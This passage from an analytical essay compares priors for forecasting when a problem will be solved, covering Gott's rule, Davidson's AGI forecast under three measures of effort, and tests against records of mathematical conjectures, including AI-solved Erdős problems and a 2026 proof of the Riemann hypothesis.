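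To get Gott's rule in this way, a forecaster has to start with a density proportional to 1/T², the shape of a Pareto distribution with α = 1. The log-uniform density, 1/T, doesn't give that rule. Caves shows that both densities are free of any time scale, but in different senses. She gets 1/T if a change of scale must leave her belief about the total duration unchanged before she has observed anything. She gets 1/T² if she already knows that the process is under way and a change of scale must leave her joint belief about its past and future unchanged.

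However long a problem has gone unsolved, the 1/T² density gives a 50% chance of success by the time the field has doubled in age. A log-uniform density without a ceiling gives a chance of zero, as explained earlier. Two people can agree to count years and that they have no time scale in mind, and still give these two answers.

In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, Monton and Kierland defend most of what Gott says, although Monton had earlier called the argument self-refuting in *Gott's Doomsday Argument* (Monton and Roush, 2001). Monton and Kierland imagine a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and finds two, one that has been spouting for minutes and another for years. Most of us would expect the older one to keep spouting for longer. They derive Gott's rule from the 1/T prior by treating the present as a random moment in the geyser's life, which introduces a second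 factor of 1/T.

They say Caves assumes that the prior describes all the geysers there will ever be, while Gott can take it to describe only those spouting now. They hold that rationality doesn't require either choice. They also think the symmetry argument for the 1/T prior, which they take from Jaynes, seldom applies in practice. For example, the Sun won't last forever, so nobody should treat minutes and billions of years alike when predicting how long a geyser will last. They accept only the looser claim that a longer past is often evidence of a longer future.

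Caves wants people to look for time scales too, and he tried to make the point with a bet. In 1999 he collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. Six were more than ten years old, and for each of these he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of reaching that age. Gott declined. Caves reports in the sequel, *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), that all six dogs had died and that he would have won every bet.

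Neither side in this exchange considers whether to count years or births. Caves's advice is still relevant to that choice, because a dog's lifespan is a fact about years of ageing, and a forecaster who knows it can tell both which quantity to measure and roughly what its upper limit is. Someone who knows nothing comparable about a research problem has no such help in choosing the quantity or estimating its limit.

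In *Against the Copernicans* (2007), the philosopher Brian Weatherson finds a contradiction in Gott's rule without using a second measure. He applies the rule to each of two imagined plays, and also to the fact that both are running. The same reasoning works for unsolved problems. Suppose one problem has been open for 70 years and another for 20. The rule gives the younger problem a 50% chance of staying open for 20 more years. But the two problems have also been open together for 20 years, so the rule also gives a 50% chance that both stay open for 20 more. The older problem is then certain to be open whenever the younger one is, so nobody could solve the older one first.

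Some of Weatherson's readers replied that the rule applies to each play separately and not to the pair. That restriction is sensible, but it requires some knowledge of plays. Someone who knew nothing would have no reason to treat "this play is running" as more basic than "both plays are running".

### What a forecaster can claim instead

The most direct response is to deny that we know nothing. A forecaster may have no idea how much effort a problem needs and still have good reason to think that success depends on one kind of effort. Shulman argued this way for counting compute in AI forecasts, basing his ceiling on how much computation evolution used. Once the forecaster has chosen a measure for causal reasons, she can use the argument from units to justify a log-uniform prior over it. The forecast is then only as good as those reasons, and a critic who thinks that ideas are scarcer than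 chips can attack them directly.

When a forecaster has only weak reasons for preferring one prior, she can keep several and report the range of their forecasts. In the cube factory, she would say that the chance of a side of 1 cm or less is between 1/8 and 1/2. For the seventy-year-old field, she would report 7.6% to 27%. Reporting a range is more honest than choosing one figure arbitrarily, and it shows a funder how much the forecast depends on the choice of prior.

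But a range of probabilities can't express complete ignorance either. Spreading the probability evenly over the nth power of the cube's side gives a chance of (1/2)^n that the side is at most half its maximum, and this can be any value between 0 and 1, depending on n. A forecaster who allows every measure can therefore say only that the chance is between 0 and 1. If she also allows every ceiling for a log-uniform prior, the chance that the next doubling of effort brings success can be anything from almost zero to one, and no amount of failure narrows that range. To get a useful range, she has to exclude some priors, which takes the same kind of knowledge that would justify a single measure.

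She can also present her prior as a model instead of claiming that it comes from ignorance. This avoids the contradictions, since nobody expects a rough approximation to hold for every quantity at once. Cotton-Barratt came close to this position when he chose a flat curve partly to simplify the algebra. Van Fraassen takes a similar view of symmetry arguments in general. They can settle a problem once someone has modelled it, but the model already contains assumptions about which quantities are relevant.

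A forecaster who adopts the log-uniform prior as a model can't claim special authority for it, so she can't dismiss a rival curve by saying that hers assumes nothing. She needs evidence that successive doublings of her chosen measure have been about equally likely to solve problems of this kind. If the record of solved problems favours another shape or measure, she should change her prior.

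## A forecast of artificial general intelligence under three measures

Tom Davidson published the AGI forecast in March 2021 for Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He put the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 at about 4% when he measured effort in years, 8% in researcher-years and 15% in compute. His weighted average was 8%. The forecast is now more than five years old, and some of its assumptions about compute have turned out far too low.

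Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since been told each year only how much effort has gone into AI research and that nobody has built AGI. He asks what probability this person should assign, at the start of 2021, to AGI being built by 2036. That date comes from a 2016 blog post in which Holden Karnofsky, who ran the organisation, put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years above 10%.

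### Failed trials and a first guess

Davidson divides effort into equal pieces, which he calls *trials*. Every trial has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. A trial can be a calendar year, a 1% rise in the total researcher-years spent on AI, or a 1% rise in the compute of the largest training run so far.

Before any work has taken place, the forecaster gives the first trial a chance of 1/N, the *first-trial probability*. With one imaginary success, as before, her chance for the next trial falls to 1/(N + n) after n failures. The chance that the next m trials all fail is then

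(N + n − 1)/(N + n) × (N + n)/(N + n + 1) × … × (N + n + m − 2)/(N + n + m − 1)

Nearly everything cancels, which leaves (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1). The chance of at least one success is therefore

m/(N + n + m − 1)

Davidson's central value for N is 300 when a trial is a calendar year. There were 64 failures from 1956 to 2020, and 16 more trials follow by the end of 2036, so the chance of AGI by then is 16/379, or 4.2%. Without the failures it would be 16/315, or 5.1%. The failures lower the forecast by less than one percentage point, so the forecast is low mostly because of the prior. Someone who expects AGI to take about 300 years learns little from the first 64.

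The answer therefore depends heavily on N. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the forecast, gives the first-trial probability as 4%, apparently a confusion with the forecast's result. A first-trial probability of 4%, or 1/25, would raise the chance of AGI by 2036 to 15%.

Davidson chooses N by comparing AGI with other achievements. He gives most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. He lists eleven that succeeded, which took a median of 75 years, and makes some allowance for the failures the list omits. A cautious reading gives AGI a 25% chance within 100 years, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300. Inventions that transformed work and society are rare enough to suggest a first-trial probability below 1/130. He also argues that if scientists were trying to build ten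 transformative technologies in 2020, a first-trial probability above 1/100 for each would imply more breakthroughs per decade than he finds believable.

He calls all of these arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more. His preferred range for the first-trial probability, 1/1000 to 1/100, gives a 1.5% to 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036.

### How the rule differs from a log-uniform prior

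When a trial is a 1% rise in total effort, Davidson's rule treats equal proportional increases in effort alike, as a log-uniform prior does. If a forecaster knew the chance of success per 1% step, her distribution over the total effort required would be Pareto. She doesn't know it, so in effect she averages over Pareto distributions with different exponents α, and each failure shifts weight towards lower values of α.

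Each failed doubling of effort raises the chance of success in the next doubling under a log-uniform prior and lowers it under Davidson's rule. Suppose both priors give an even chance of success within the first 18 doublings. The log-uniform prior then has a ceiling at 36 doublings, and the chance for the next doubling rises from 2.8% at the start to 3.8% after ten failed doublings and 17% after thirty. Under Davidson's rule, which has no ceiling, the chance falls from 5.3% to 3.4% and then to 2.0% at the same points.

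For this reason he advises against his rule when a forecaster is confident of an upper limit. Suppose she is sure that AGI needs more than 10^20 operations and 90% sure that it needs no more than 10^40. Fitted to these beliefs, with each factor of ten as a trial, his rule puts more than half of the probability below 10^23. Because the rule has a long tail, it can leave only 10% above 10^40 if it puts most of the rest near 10^20. A log-uniform prior can spread the 90% evenly over the factors of ten between 10^20 and 10^40.

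### From calendar years to researcher-years

A forecaster who switches from years to researcher-years needs a new first-trial probability, because each trial is now a 1% increase in total effort instead of a year. A fresh guess could easily contradict her first forecast, so Davidson derives the new probability from the one used for calendar years.

His estimate of 1/300 came from fields whose research effort was growing, so it already reflects ordinary growth. He takes ordinary growth to be 4.3% a year, the average for American research since the 1930s. He then sets the new first-trial probability so that a field growing at this rate gets the same forecast in researcher-years as in calendar years. Counting researcher-years therefore raises the forecast for AI only if AI research grows faster than 4.3% a year.

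A total that grows 4.3% a year rises by 1% about 4.2 times a year, while one that grows 11% does so about 10.5 times. One year of AI research therefore counts as about two and a half ordinary years. The 64 years of failure become 159 ordinary years and the next 16 become 40, so the rule gives a probability of 40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or 8.0%. Davidson's figure is 7.9%.

Tripling the growth rate from 7% to 21% raises the probability only from 6.0% to 11%, because faster growth adds past failures as well as future chances. However fast the field had grown, the probability could not have exceeded 20%, the share of the eighty years from 1956 to 2036 that falls after 2020.

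The choice of reference rate is harder to defend. Growth varies widely between fields, and Davidson admits that any single figure is somewhat arbitrary. If the reference rate were 8.6%, the high end for individual fields, the forecast in researcher-years would fall from 7.9% to 5.1%, not far above the calendar figure. The apparent effect of counting researchers therefore depends as much on growth in other fields as on growth in AI research.

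### From researcher-years to compute

For compute, Davidson uses the link X introduced earlier, which makes one doubling of total researcher-years as likely to produce AGI as X doublings of the largest training run. In his central case, AGI has an even chance of arriving within the first 18 doublings of researcher-years or, with X = 5, within the first 91 doublings of compute.

He then forecast the largest training run in 2036, assuming that the price of compute would fall another hundredfold. That run costs $100 million in his conservative case and $100 billion in his aggressive case, although one of his table headings misprints the aggressive figure as $100 million.

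The table puts all three measures into the same form. The chance in each row is the effort added by 2036 divided by the sum of the three amounts of effort. The figures are the author's calculations and agree with Davidson's results to within a percentage point.

| Measure | Effort for an even chance | Effort up to 2020 | Effort added by 2036 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 299 | 64 | 16 | 4.2% |
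| Doublings of researcher-years | 18 | 9.6 | 2.4 | 8.0% |
| Doublings of compute, conservative spending | 91 | 59 | 11 | 6.9% |
| Doublings of compute, aggressive spending | 91 | 59 | 21 | 12% |

With conservative spending, counting compute gives a lower chance of AGI than counting researcher-years, even though compute grows much faster. When X is 5, eleven doublings of compute equal only 2.2 doublings of researcher-years, and Davidson expected 2.4. Counting compute gives the higher chance only if compute doubles more than X times as often as researcher-years.

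He based X on progress in image recognition, which is weak evidence for AGI as a whole. If X were 1, the chances would be 13% under conservative spending and 22% under aggressive spending. If X were 10, they would be 4.4% and 8.1%.

### The contribution of a later start date

The two spending cases average about 10%. Davidson reached 15% for compute by adding three models based on biology, which rest on estimates of how much computation natural processes used to produce human intelligence.

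One model gives AGI an even chance of arriving by the time a training run uses about 10^24 operations, the number a brain performs in its first 30 years. It counts failures from 1956. Another gives AGI an even chance by about 10^41 operations, the number performed by all nervous systems during evolution. It starts counting failures only at 10^21 operations, enough to run something as powerful as a human brain for two weeks. Davidson argues that any smaller amount could not have been enough, because developers would have to run an AGI for about that long to find its faults.

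The remaining model is a true log-uniform prior. It spreads 80% of the probability evenly across the 20 factors of ten between 10^21 and 10^41 operations, so each has a 4% chance, and it leaves the other 20% above that range. By 2020, failure had ruled out 2.7 factors of ten, leaving 89% of the original probability. Conservative spending covers 3.3 more, which hold 13% of the original probability. Dividing 13% by 89% gives a 15% chance of success.

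| Compute model | Start of the count | Conservative spending | Aggressive spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived from researcher-years, X = 5 | 1956 | 7% | 13% |
| Brain's first 30 years | 1956 | 9% | 16% |
| Evolution | 10^21 operations | 13% | 22% |
| Log-uniform | 10^21 operations | 15% | 29% |

Davidson weights the four models equally. Two of them start at 10^21 operations, and GPT-3, the largest training run in 2020, had used about 300 times that. Those two models therefore include about eight doublings of failure and exclude the fifty or so before them. Without a late start, the central estimate for compute is about 12%. So even the 15% figure depends partly on the late start, not only on counting compute instead of time.

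The evidence behind it is also different. The isolated forecaster is not supposed to know how much computation AGI might need, and Davidson concedes that the biological models depart somewhat from the spirit of the exercise. He included them because their answers were broadly similar to those from his other method.

### Three answers and their average

The choice of measure matters most for forecasters who start out fairly optimistic. The table shows Davidson's results for low, central and high assumptions about growth, spending and the first-trial probability. The last column combines his high assumptions with a count that starts in 2000, around when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable.

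| Measure | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The measures hardly differ in the low column, because a forecaster who expects AGI to take a thousand years gives it little chance by 2036 even if effort grows quickly. In the high column, past failures lower the forecast noticeably, so ignoring those before 2000 raises it.

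Davidson gave the three measures equal weight. He thought researcher-years and compute used more information than calendar years but required more speculation, and that these considerations roughly cancelled out. In his final calculation, he started with 30% on each measure and 10% on AGI being impossible.

He then updated the weights to reflect that AGI had not arrived by 2020. A measure loses weight if it had given AGI a better chance of arriving by then. For example, a forecaster who started with equal weight on calendar years and researcher-years would have 44% on researcher-years by 2020. If she had paired calendar years with compute and set X at 1, the weight on compute would have dropped to 23%, because that version had made early success much more likely. Measures that imply a high chance of AGI in the near future therefore tend to lose weight, unless they start counting late and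 so include few failures.

The final calculation gave 7.5%, which Davidson reports as about 8%. Combining several low assumptions gave 1%, and combining several high ones gave 18%. His central chance of AGI by 2100 was 20%.

He also varied what counted as a trial without calibration, using Laplace's first-trial probability of one half each time. The chance of AGI by 2036 then ranged from 14% to 71%, with the highest figure coming from treating every researcher-year as a trial. With so many trials, the chance is almost exactly the share of all effort up to 2036 that is still to come. That share is 20% in calendar years, but 71% in researcher-years if their total grows 3.4-fold in sixteen years, or about 8% a year.

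If effort is counted in 1% rises instead of single researcher-years, the uncalibrated figure returns to 20% for any steady rate of growth, because every year then has the same number of steps. Much of the uncalibrated spread comes from the unreasonable claim that the first researcher-year had a 50% chance of producing AGI, which calibration removes. The central answers still differ by a factor of almost four because the inputs grow at different rates and the compute models use different evidence.

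### Objections to the trials

Davidson published reviews of the forecast from three sets of academics, along with his replies. One point of contention was whether it makes sense to treat research as a series of trials. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* argued that there is no clear-cut first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability that bears on every later trial. Research also builds on itself, so AGI could hardly have arrived in 1957, yet the rule makes 1957 the most likely single year.

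Davidson discusses this problem in his reply to the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. He accepts that the trials are unrealistic but says his results don't depend on them. A forecaster can ignore the trials and treat the rule as a curve that shows how much effort AGI might need. He thinks any other reasonable curve would change the chance of AGI by 2036 by less than a factor of two, provided it was based on his views on the difficulty of AGI, the evidence from failure and the growth of inputs. He calls his argument for this inconclusive.

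He tested one alternative, in which AGI requires several independent achievements, each with its own unknown difficulty. He kept the chance of completing all of them within 100 years at 25%. The chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred, because early success becomes less likely and more of the 25% falls in later decades. A version in which the achievements must come one after another gave a similar result.

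This reply works for the isolated forecaster, who doesn't know how many achievements are still missing. If she learned that several were missing, her forecast could fall sharply. If each missing achievement had a 50% chance of success on the first trial, then after 64 years of failure the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20% with one missing achievement and 0.8% with three independent ones. An AI researcher in 2020 could have named abilities that no system had, but could not have said how independent they were. The objection is therefore stronger against using the forecast directly than against the forecast as Davidson framed it.

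Another objection is that dividing effort into 1% steps is arbitrary, because effort is continuous. Davidson's calculations use steps of 0.01%, and he found that smaller steps made no difference. He rejected single researcher-years as trials, partly because each new year in an exponentially growing field would bring a fixed share of all the trials so far. After a thousand years of failure, a forecaster would therefore be as hopeful about the next year as she had been centuries earlier.

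A third possibility is to count each 1% increase in the number of researchers working in a given year as a trial. Doubling the workforce then adds the same number of trials to that year, whatever its initial size. This measure accounts for researchers getting in one another's way, but not for discoveries becoming harder over time. Davidson found its forecasts plausible, but he could not derive it from the standard economic model of research, whereas he could derive the measure based on 1% rises in the total.

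The economist Robin Hanson wrote in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) that an ideal mathematical paper makes its assumptions clear in the abstract and introduction, while readers of other papers have to dig for them. Davidson's summary explains the first-trial probability at length but mentions neither the 4.3% reference rate nor X, although a plausible change to either can cut a forecast by a third.

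Another academic reviewer called the work the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI would arrive, but would not have bet money on its conclusions. He objected to merging different forecasts into one probability because this hides how unsure the forecaster is. He also thought that more people would have come up with more possible factors, and so more ways to define a trial. Davidson agreed that the forecast probably left out unknown considerations. He replied that he had wanted to start with the simplest version, and that a single probability is enough for someone who wants to maximise the average value of the outcome.

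### Compute assumptions overtaken by 2026

The largest training runs have grown much faster than Davidson's conservative case allowed. If training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports, then starting from GPT-3's $4.6 million in 2020 they reach $100 million, the conservative figure for 2036, by about 2023. Davidson's hundredfold fall in the price of compute was also cautious, since it implies 33% more compute per dollar each year, compared with the recent 49% for chips.

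In the conservative case, the compute used in the largest run grows about 2,200-fold between 2020 and 2036. It grows 22,000-fold in the central case, which uses the $1 billion run from Davidson's final calculation, and 2.2 million-fold in the aggressive case. The training compute of leading language models has grown 10,000-fold since 2020. If the largest run kept pace, it now uses about 3 × 10^27 operations, which is more than four times the conservative level for 2036 and nearly half the central one.

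This is also about 3,000 times the 10^24 operations by which one of the biological models gave AGI an even chance. The absence of AGI at this level is only weak evidence against the model, because it sets no upper limit on the operations AGI might need. It gave a 46% chance that AGI would still not exist at 3 × 10^27 operations.

If AGI in Davidson's sense, which includes costing no more than a human, has not arrived by the end of 2026, his rule gives the chance that it arrives in the following ten years. The result for compute depends on how long compute keeps growing. Fivefold growth each year until 2036 is not credible. Even with chips improving by 49% a year, the largest training run would become about 180,000 times as expensive. If the largest run cost $1 billion today, its counterpart in 2036 would cost more than the world's annual output.

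The table uses two less extreme cases (author's calculation). In one, the largest run reaches Davidson's aggressive level in 2036. In the other, compute grows fivefold a year until 2030 and then only as fast as chips improve.

| Compute model | Aggressive level reached in 2036 | Fivefold growth until 2030, then 49% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Derived from researcher-years, X = 5 | 5% | 7% |
| Brain's first 30 years | 6% | 9% |
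| Evolution | 8% | 13% |
| Log-uniform | 13% | 21% |
| Average | 8% | 12% |

Measuring effort in compute therefore gives an 8% to 12% chance of AGI in the ten years to 2036, compared with Davidson's 15% for the sixteen years from 2021. Much of the growth he expected by 2036 has already happened without producing AGI. The chance is still this high only because compute now looks likely to grow well beyond the levels he considered most plausible.

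Over the same ten years, counting calendar years gives 10/(300 + 70 + 10 − 1), or 2.6%. Counting researcher-years gives 5.0% if they keep growing 11% a year. Weighting the three measures equally would give between 5% and 7%. Davidson calculated that five more years of failure, up to 2025, would lower his central forecast from 8.0% to 4.6%.

None of these figures reflects what AI systems can do. Davidson warned that his framework is of little use when people can measure both how far a project has come and how fast it is moving. The time horizons described earlier now provide such a measure for software tasks, although they don't cover every cognitive task in his definition of AGI. Anyone who has followed AI since 2020 has much better evidence than the isolated forecaster, and should move the rule's forecast for AGI earlier or later depending on that evidence.

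## Mathematical conjectures as a test of calendar time against effort

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives or the forecast period ends. Mathematical conjectures, statements proposed but not yet proved or disproved, allow an earlier test because there are hundreds of them and most have known dates. They also suit a model with a single threshold, since a complete proof or counterexample settles a conjecture. Their record may show whether the chance of success depends on a problem's age or on the work put into it.

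### What the two measures predict

If calendar time is the right measure, a Pareto belief gives a conjecture of age T a yearly chance of about α/T of being resolved. A conjecture that has been open for 200 years is then a tenth as likely to be resolved next year as one that has been open for 20. Under a log-uniform prior on calendar time, the yearly chance also falls with age until the age is fairly close to the prior's ceiling. If effort is the right measure and cumulative effort grows by a constant percentage each year, a Pareto belief gives the same yearly chance at any age.

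The contrast is weaker for young conjectures, because total effort grows quickly at first, as in any new field. If yearly effort grows 3.5% a year, the total rises by 12% in the year after a conjecture turns 10, 5.4% in the year after it turns 30 and 3.6% in the year after it turns 100. Under both measures, the yearly chance of a solution falls for the first few decades, so only older conjectures can be used to distinguish between the two measures.

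### A half-life of 117 years

In 2014, AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the dates on which mathematicians proposed and resolved them. It updated the list in 2020. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) uses this list to estimate the share of conjectures still open at each age.

Many of the conjectures were still open, so nobody knew how long they would take to resolve. The study used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. At each age when a conjecture was resolved, the calculation includes only the conjectures that had reached that age unresolved. If 50 conjectures were still open after 40 years and one was then resolved, the estimated share still open drops by a fiftieth of its previous value. A conjecture that is open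 today counts up to its present age and then leaves the calculation.

An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the result closely. This means an open conjecture has the same chance of being resolved each year regardless of its age: 1 − 2^(−1/117), or about 0.6%.

We would expect this pattern for old conjectures if effort grew steadily. If the relevant effort grew 3.5% a year, it doubled every 20 years, and the chance of success per doubling was about 11% (author's calculation), which corresponds to an α of 0.17. But the 3.5% is an assumption. With 2% growth the chance per doubling would be 19%, and with 7% growth it would be 6%. The data don't measure effort, so they can't show which figure is right. They would look the same if effort made no difference and every conjecture had a fixed chance of being resolved each year.

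The fit does not exclude calendar time either. The table shows the share of open conjectures that are resolved while their age doubles, according to the exponential curve and two beliefs about calendar time (author's calculation). The Pareto belief matches the curve in the first row.

| Age | Exponential, half-life 117 years | Pareto in calendar time | Log-uniform in calendar time, ceiling 600 years |
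|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 100 years | 26% | 26% | 28% |
| 100 to 200 years | 45% | 26% | 39% |
| 200 to 400 years | 69% | 26% | 63% |

The Pareto belief does badly after the first century. The log-uniform prior does much better, because its yearly chance of resolution stays between about 0.45% and 0.8% for conjectures aged 50 to 400 years. Distinguishing its predictions from the exponential ones would take many old conjectures, and Bergal warns that the latter hundred years contain few data points. The fit also omits the last point, at 750 years, because no conjecture was still open then and the spreadsheet could not take the logarithm of zero.

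### Forgotten conjectures and mixed difficulty

Bergal lists several ways memory could distort the sample. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which raises the apparent chance of success for old conjectures. They may also pay more attention to conjectures that turned out to be hard. A conjecture solved within a year or two is now known simply as a theorem, and leaving it out lowers the apparent chance of success in the first few years. Together these biases could make a falling yearly chance look constant, so the exponential fit is weak evidence against the calendar rule.

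Mixed difficulty has the opposite effect. Suppose half of all conjectures have a 2% chance of being resolved each year and the other half have a 0.2% chance. At first, mathematicians resolve 1.1% of them a year. After a century, they have resolved most of the easier half and resolve only 0.45% of the remainder a year, although no single conjecture has become less likely to be resolved. A declining rate across many conjectures would therefore not show that age itself affects a conjecture's chance of being resolved. A constant rate might mean that growing effort has offset the loss of the easy cases, or that the sample never included easy cases.

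The list itself may also be flawed. A commenter on the forum version of *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace’s rule of succession performs* pointed out that the list contains no conjecture proved between 2014 and 2020. At a rate of 0.6% a year, mathematicians should have solved three or four of a hundred open conjectures in that time. Another reader asked whether mathematicians had tried to square the circle in every year between antiquity and 1882, when the problem was settled. If they hadn't, two thousand years without a solution provide much less evidence than they seem to.

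### Sempere's 206 conjectures

Sempere describes a better-designed test in the post under which those comments appear, *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace’s rule of succession performs*. He took 206 conjectures from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in mathematics and forecast how many would be solved. Because he fixed the list in advance, memory of the solutions could not affect which conjectures he included. He left out problems without a full Wikipedia page or a long enough section, approximated some of the dates, and used the oldest version where several were equivalent.

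He put the chance that an n-year-old conjecture is resolved in the next year at 1/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule with yearly trials. The length of the trial hardly matters here, since a twenty-year-old conjecture gets 4.5% with yearly trials and 4.8% with monthly ones, close to what the time-invariant rule gives. His code, *Calculating the Laplace probability for unsolved mathematical conjectures*, runs 10,000 simulations of the outcome, starting from the end of November 2022. The next table compares his results with those from a constant 0.6% chance a year (author's calculation).

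| Window | Closes | Calendar rule, average | Calendar rule, 90% interval | Constant 0.6%, average | Constant 0.6%, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Late 2025 | 10.7 | 6 to 16 | 3.6 | 1 to 7 |
| 5 years | Late 2027 | 17.2 | 11 to 24 | 6.0 | 2 to 10 |
| 10 years | Late 2032 | 31.2 | 23 to 40 | 11.8 | 7 to 18 |

Sempere planned to count the solutions after three, five and ten years, and to become more sceptical of the rule if the number fell outside his widest interval. The three-year mark has passed, but he does not appear to have published a count. Someone could also test the rule on past data, as he suggested, by taking Wikipedia's list from 2015 and counting the solutions since then.

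A three-year count would be useful because the window ended just before AI systems began to solve open problems on their own. The calendar rule gives about six and a half further solutions in the following two years. If the true number is several times higher, the predictions from both the calendar rule and the constant rate will have been too low, and a sudden increase in effort will be the obvious explanation.

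However, both sets of intervals treat the conjectures as independent. A commenter argued that their chances of being solved rise and fall together, which makes the experiment more like one draw than 206. For example, a new AI system that can solve several of them at once would raise their chances together.

### Counting the Erdős problems

Paul Erdős posed well over a thousand problems before his death in 1996. The mathematician Thomas Bloom lists them on a website that has become an informal test for AI. Willems, in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, tracked the site's database from September 2025 to 17 October 2026. The resolved share rose from 35.5% to 47.2%, and 177 problems already on the list changed to resolved. The number of unresolved problems rose only from 640 to 645, because the database grew by 229 problems.

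If a typical open problem is about fifty years old, the calendar rule predicts that around 13 of 650 will be solved in that time. More than ten times as many changed status, but a change of status isn't always a new solution. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, 111 problems changed to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, some because people had found or checked a proof from years earlier. The pace since then has therefore risen from between five and six a month to about 13, not from one a month.

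AI systems have contributed to both kinds of change. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported on 700 conjectures that the site listed as open. The team had solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. A few weeks earlier two enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, had announced what they believed was the first Erdős problem solved by an AI system alone. Within hours another user found that Erdős had settled it in 1977, but their next claim, on 4 January, held up.

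*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) explains that many of the problems AI solved were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until the website revived them. The solutions were straightforward variations on known techniques. An effort measure predicts that such problems should be solved first. A neglected fifty-year-old problem may have had only a few weeks of work, so another week is a large proportional increase, but it adds almost nothing to the total for a famous problem of the same age. The calendar rule gives both problems the same chance of being solved in that week. This is some of the better evidence in the record for using effort rather than calendar time, though neglected problems may also be easier.

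### Lists fixed in advance

A count of solutions is hard to interpret without the number of attempts, and Adamczewski and Bloom call announcements that give only the solutions "a numerator without a denominator". On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems, each for less than $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had tried at that price without success.

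Their own test used a known number of problems, so its success rate can be calculated. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026, looking for the most interesting and difficult and setting no upper limit on difficulty. Three of them are rival answers to one question and two are parts of another, so the 68 conjectures cover 65 problems. Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October. Bloom estimates that AI systems had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

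The calendar rule fails badly here. Erdős died thirty years ago, so nearly all the problems are at least that old, and the rule gives each at most about a 3% chance of being solved per year. Under the rule, the expected number of solutions from the whole list in three months is about 0.5. The 17 solutions aren't independent, because many came from one release by OpenAI, but even a single batch of this size would be extremely unlikely under the rule.

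That release, on 6 October, contained 722 papers on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. OpenAI had to withdraw three proofs within days and repair 14 others.

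Weaker systems have produced lower figures. In May 2026 another DeepMind team reported that an agent had resolved nine of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars each. Adamczewski and Bloom examined the results and found that the nine statements belonged to seven problems, and that the agent had unambiguously resolved only four of them.

### The Riemann hypothesis and other famous cases

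In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that certain zeros of the zeta function, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spaced, all lie on one line. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records separate checks that also found no errors.

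The table gives the chance that the calendar rule, 1/(n + 2), assigned to this and three other resolutions in the year they happened.

| Conjecture | Proposed | Outcome in 2026 | Calendar rule's chance for that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | Proved in November | 0.6% |
| Erdős's first problem, on sets whose subsets all have different sums | 1931 | Disproved | 1.0% |
| Jacobian conjecture, on when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse | 1939 | Disproved in three dimensions in July | 1.1% |
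| Unit distance conjecture, on how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart | 1946 | Disproved in May | 1.2% |

Multiplying the four chances gives about 1 in 120 million, but this figure is meaningless because the table contains only conjectures that were settled. Under the rule, four or five conjectures from a list of 400, each about ninety years old, would be expected to be settled in an ordinary year, and someone could always make a table of those afterwards. P versus NP (1971), the Hodge conjecture (1950) and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture (1960s) are as famous as any in the table and were still open in late November 2026. All three, like the Riemann hypothesis, are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, a list that dates from 2000.

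The Riemann hypothesis is also a poor case for choosing between the two historical rates, because they cross at almost exactly its age of 167 years. At that age, the calendar rule gives 1/169, or 0.6%, and the half-life of 117 years also gives 0.6%.

The Riemann hypothesis better illustrates how much both rules ignore. OpenAI's October release included a proof that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, the first result to exclude a whole strip. Leech and colleagues quote a mathematician who said nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the full hypothesis. Anyone following the field would have raised their estimate at once. The calendar rule would have given a full proof about a 0.07% chance over the 45 days before it appeared.

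Some entries also depend on what counts as a solution. Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which he found using Claude Fable 5, is in three-dimensional space and doesn't by itself settle the two-dimensional case. A count that gives the conjecture a single threshold has to place it either at this counterexample or at the resolution of the two-dimensional case.

### What a count of compute would have predicted

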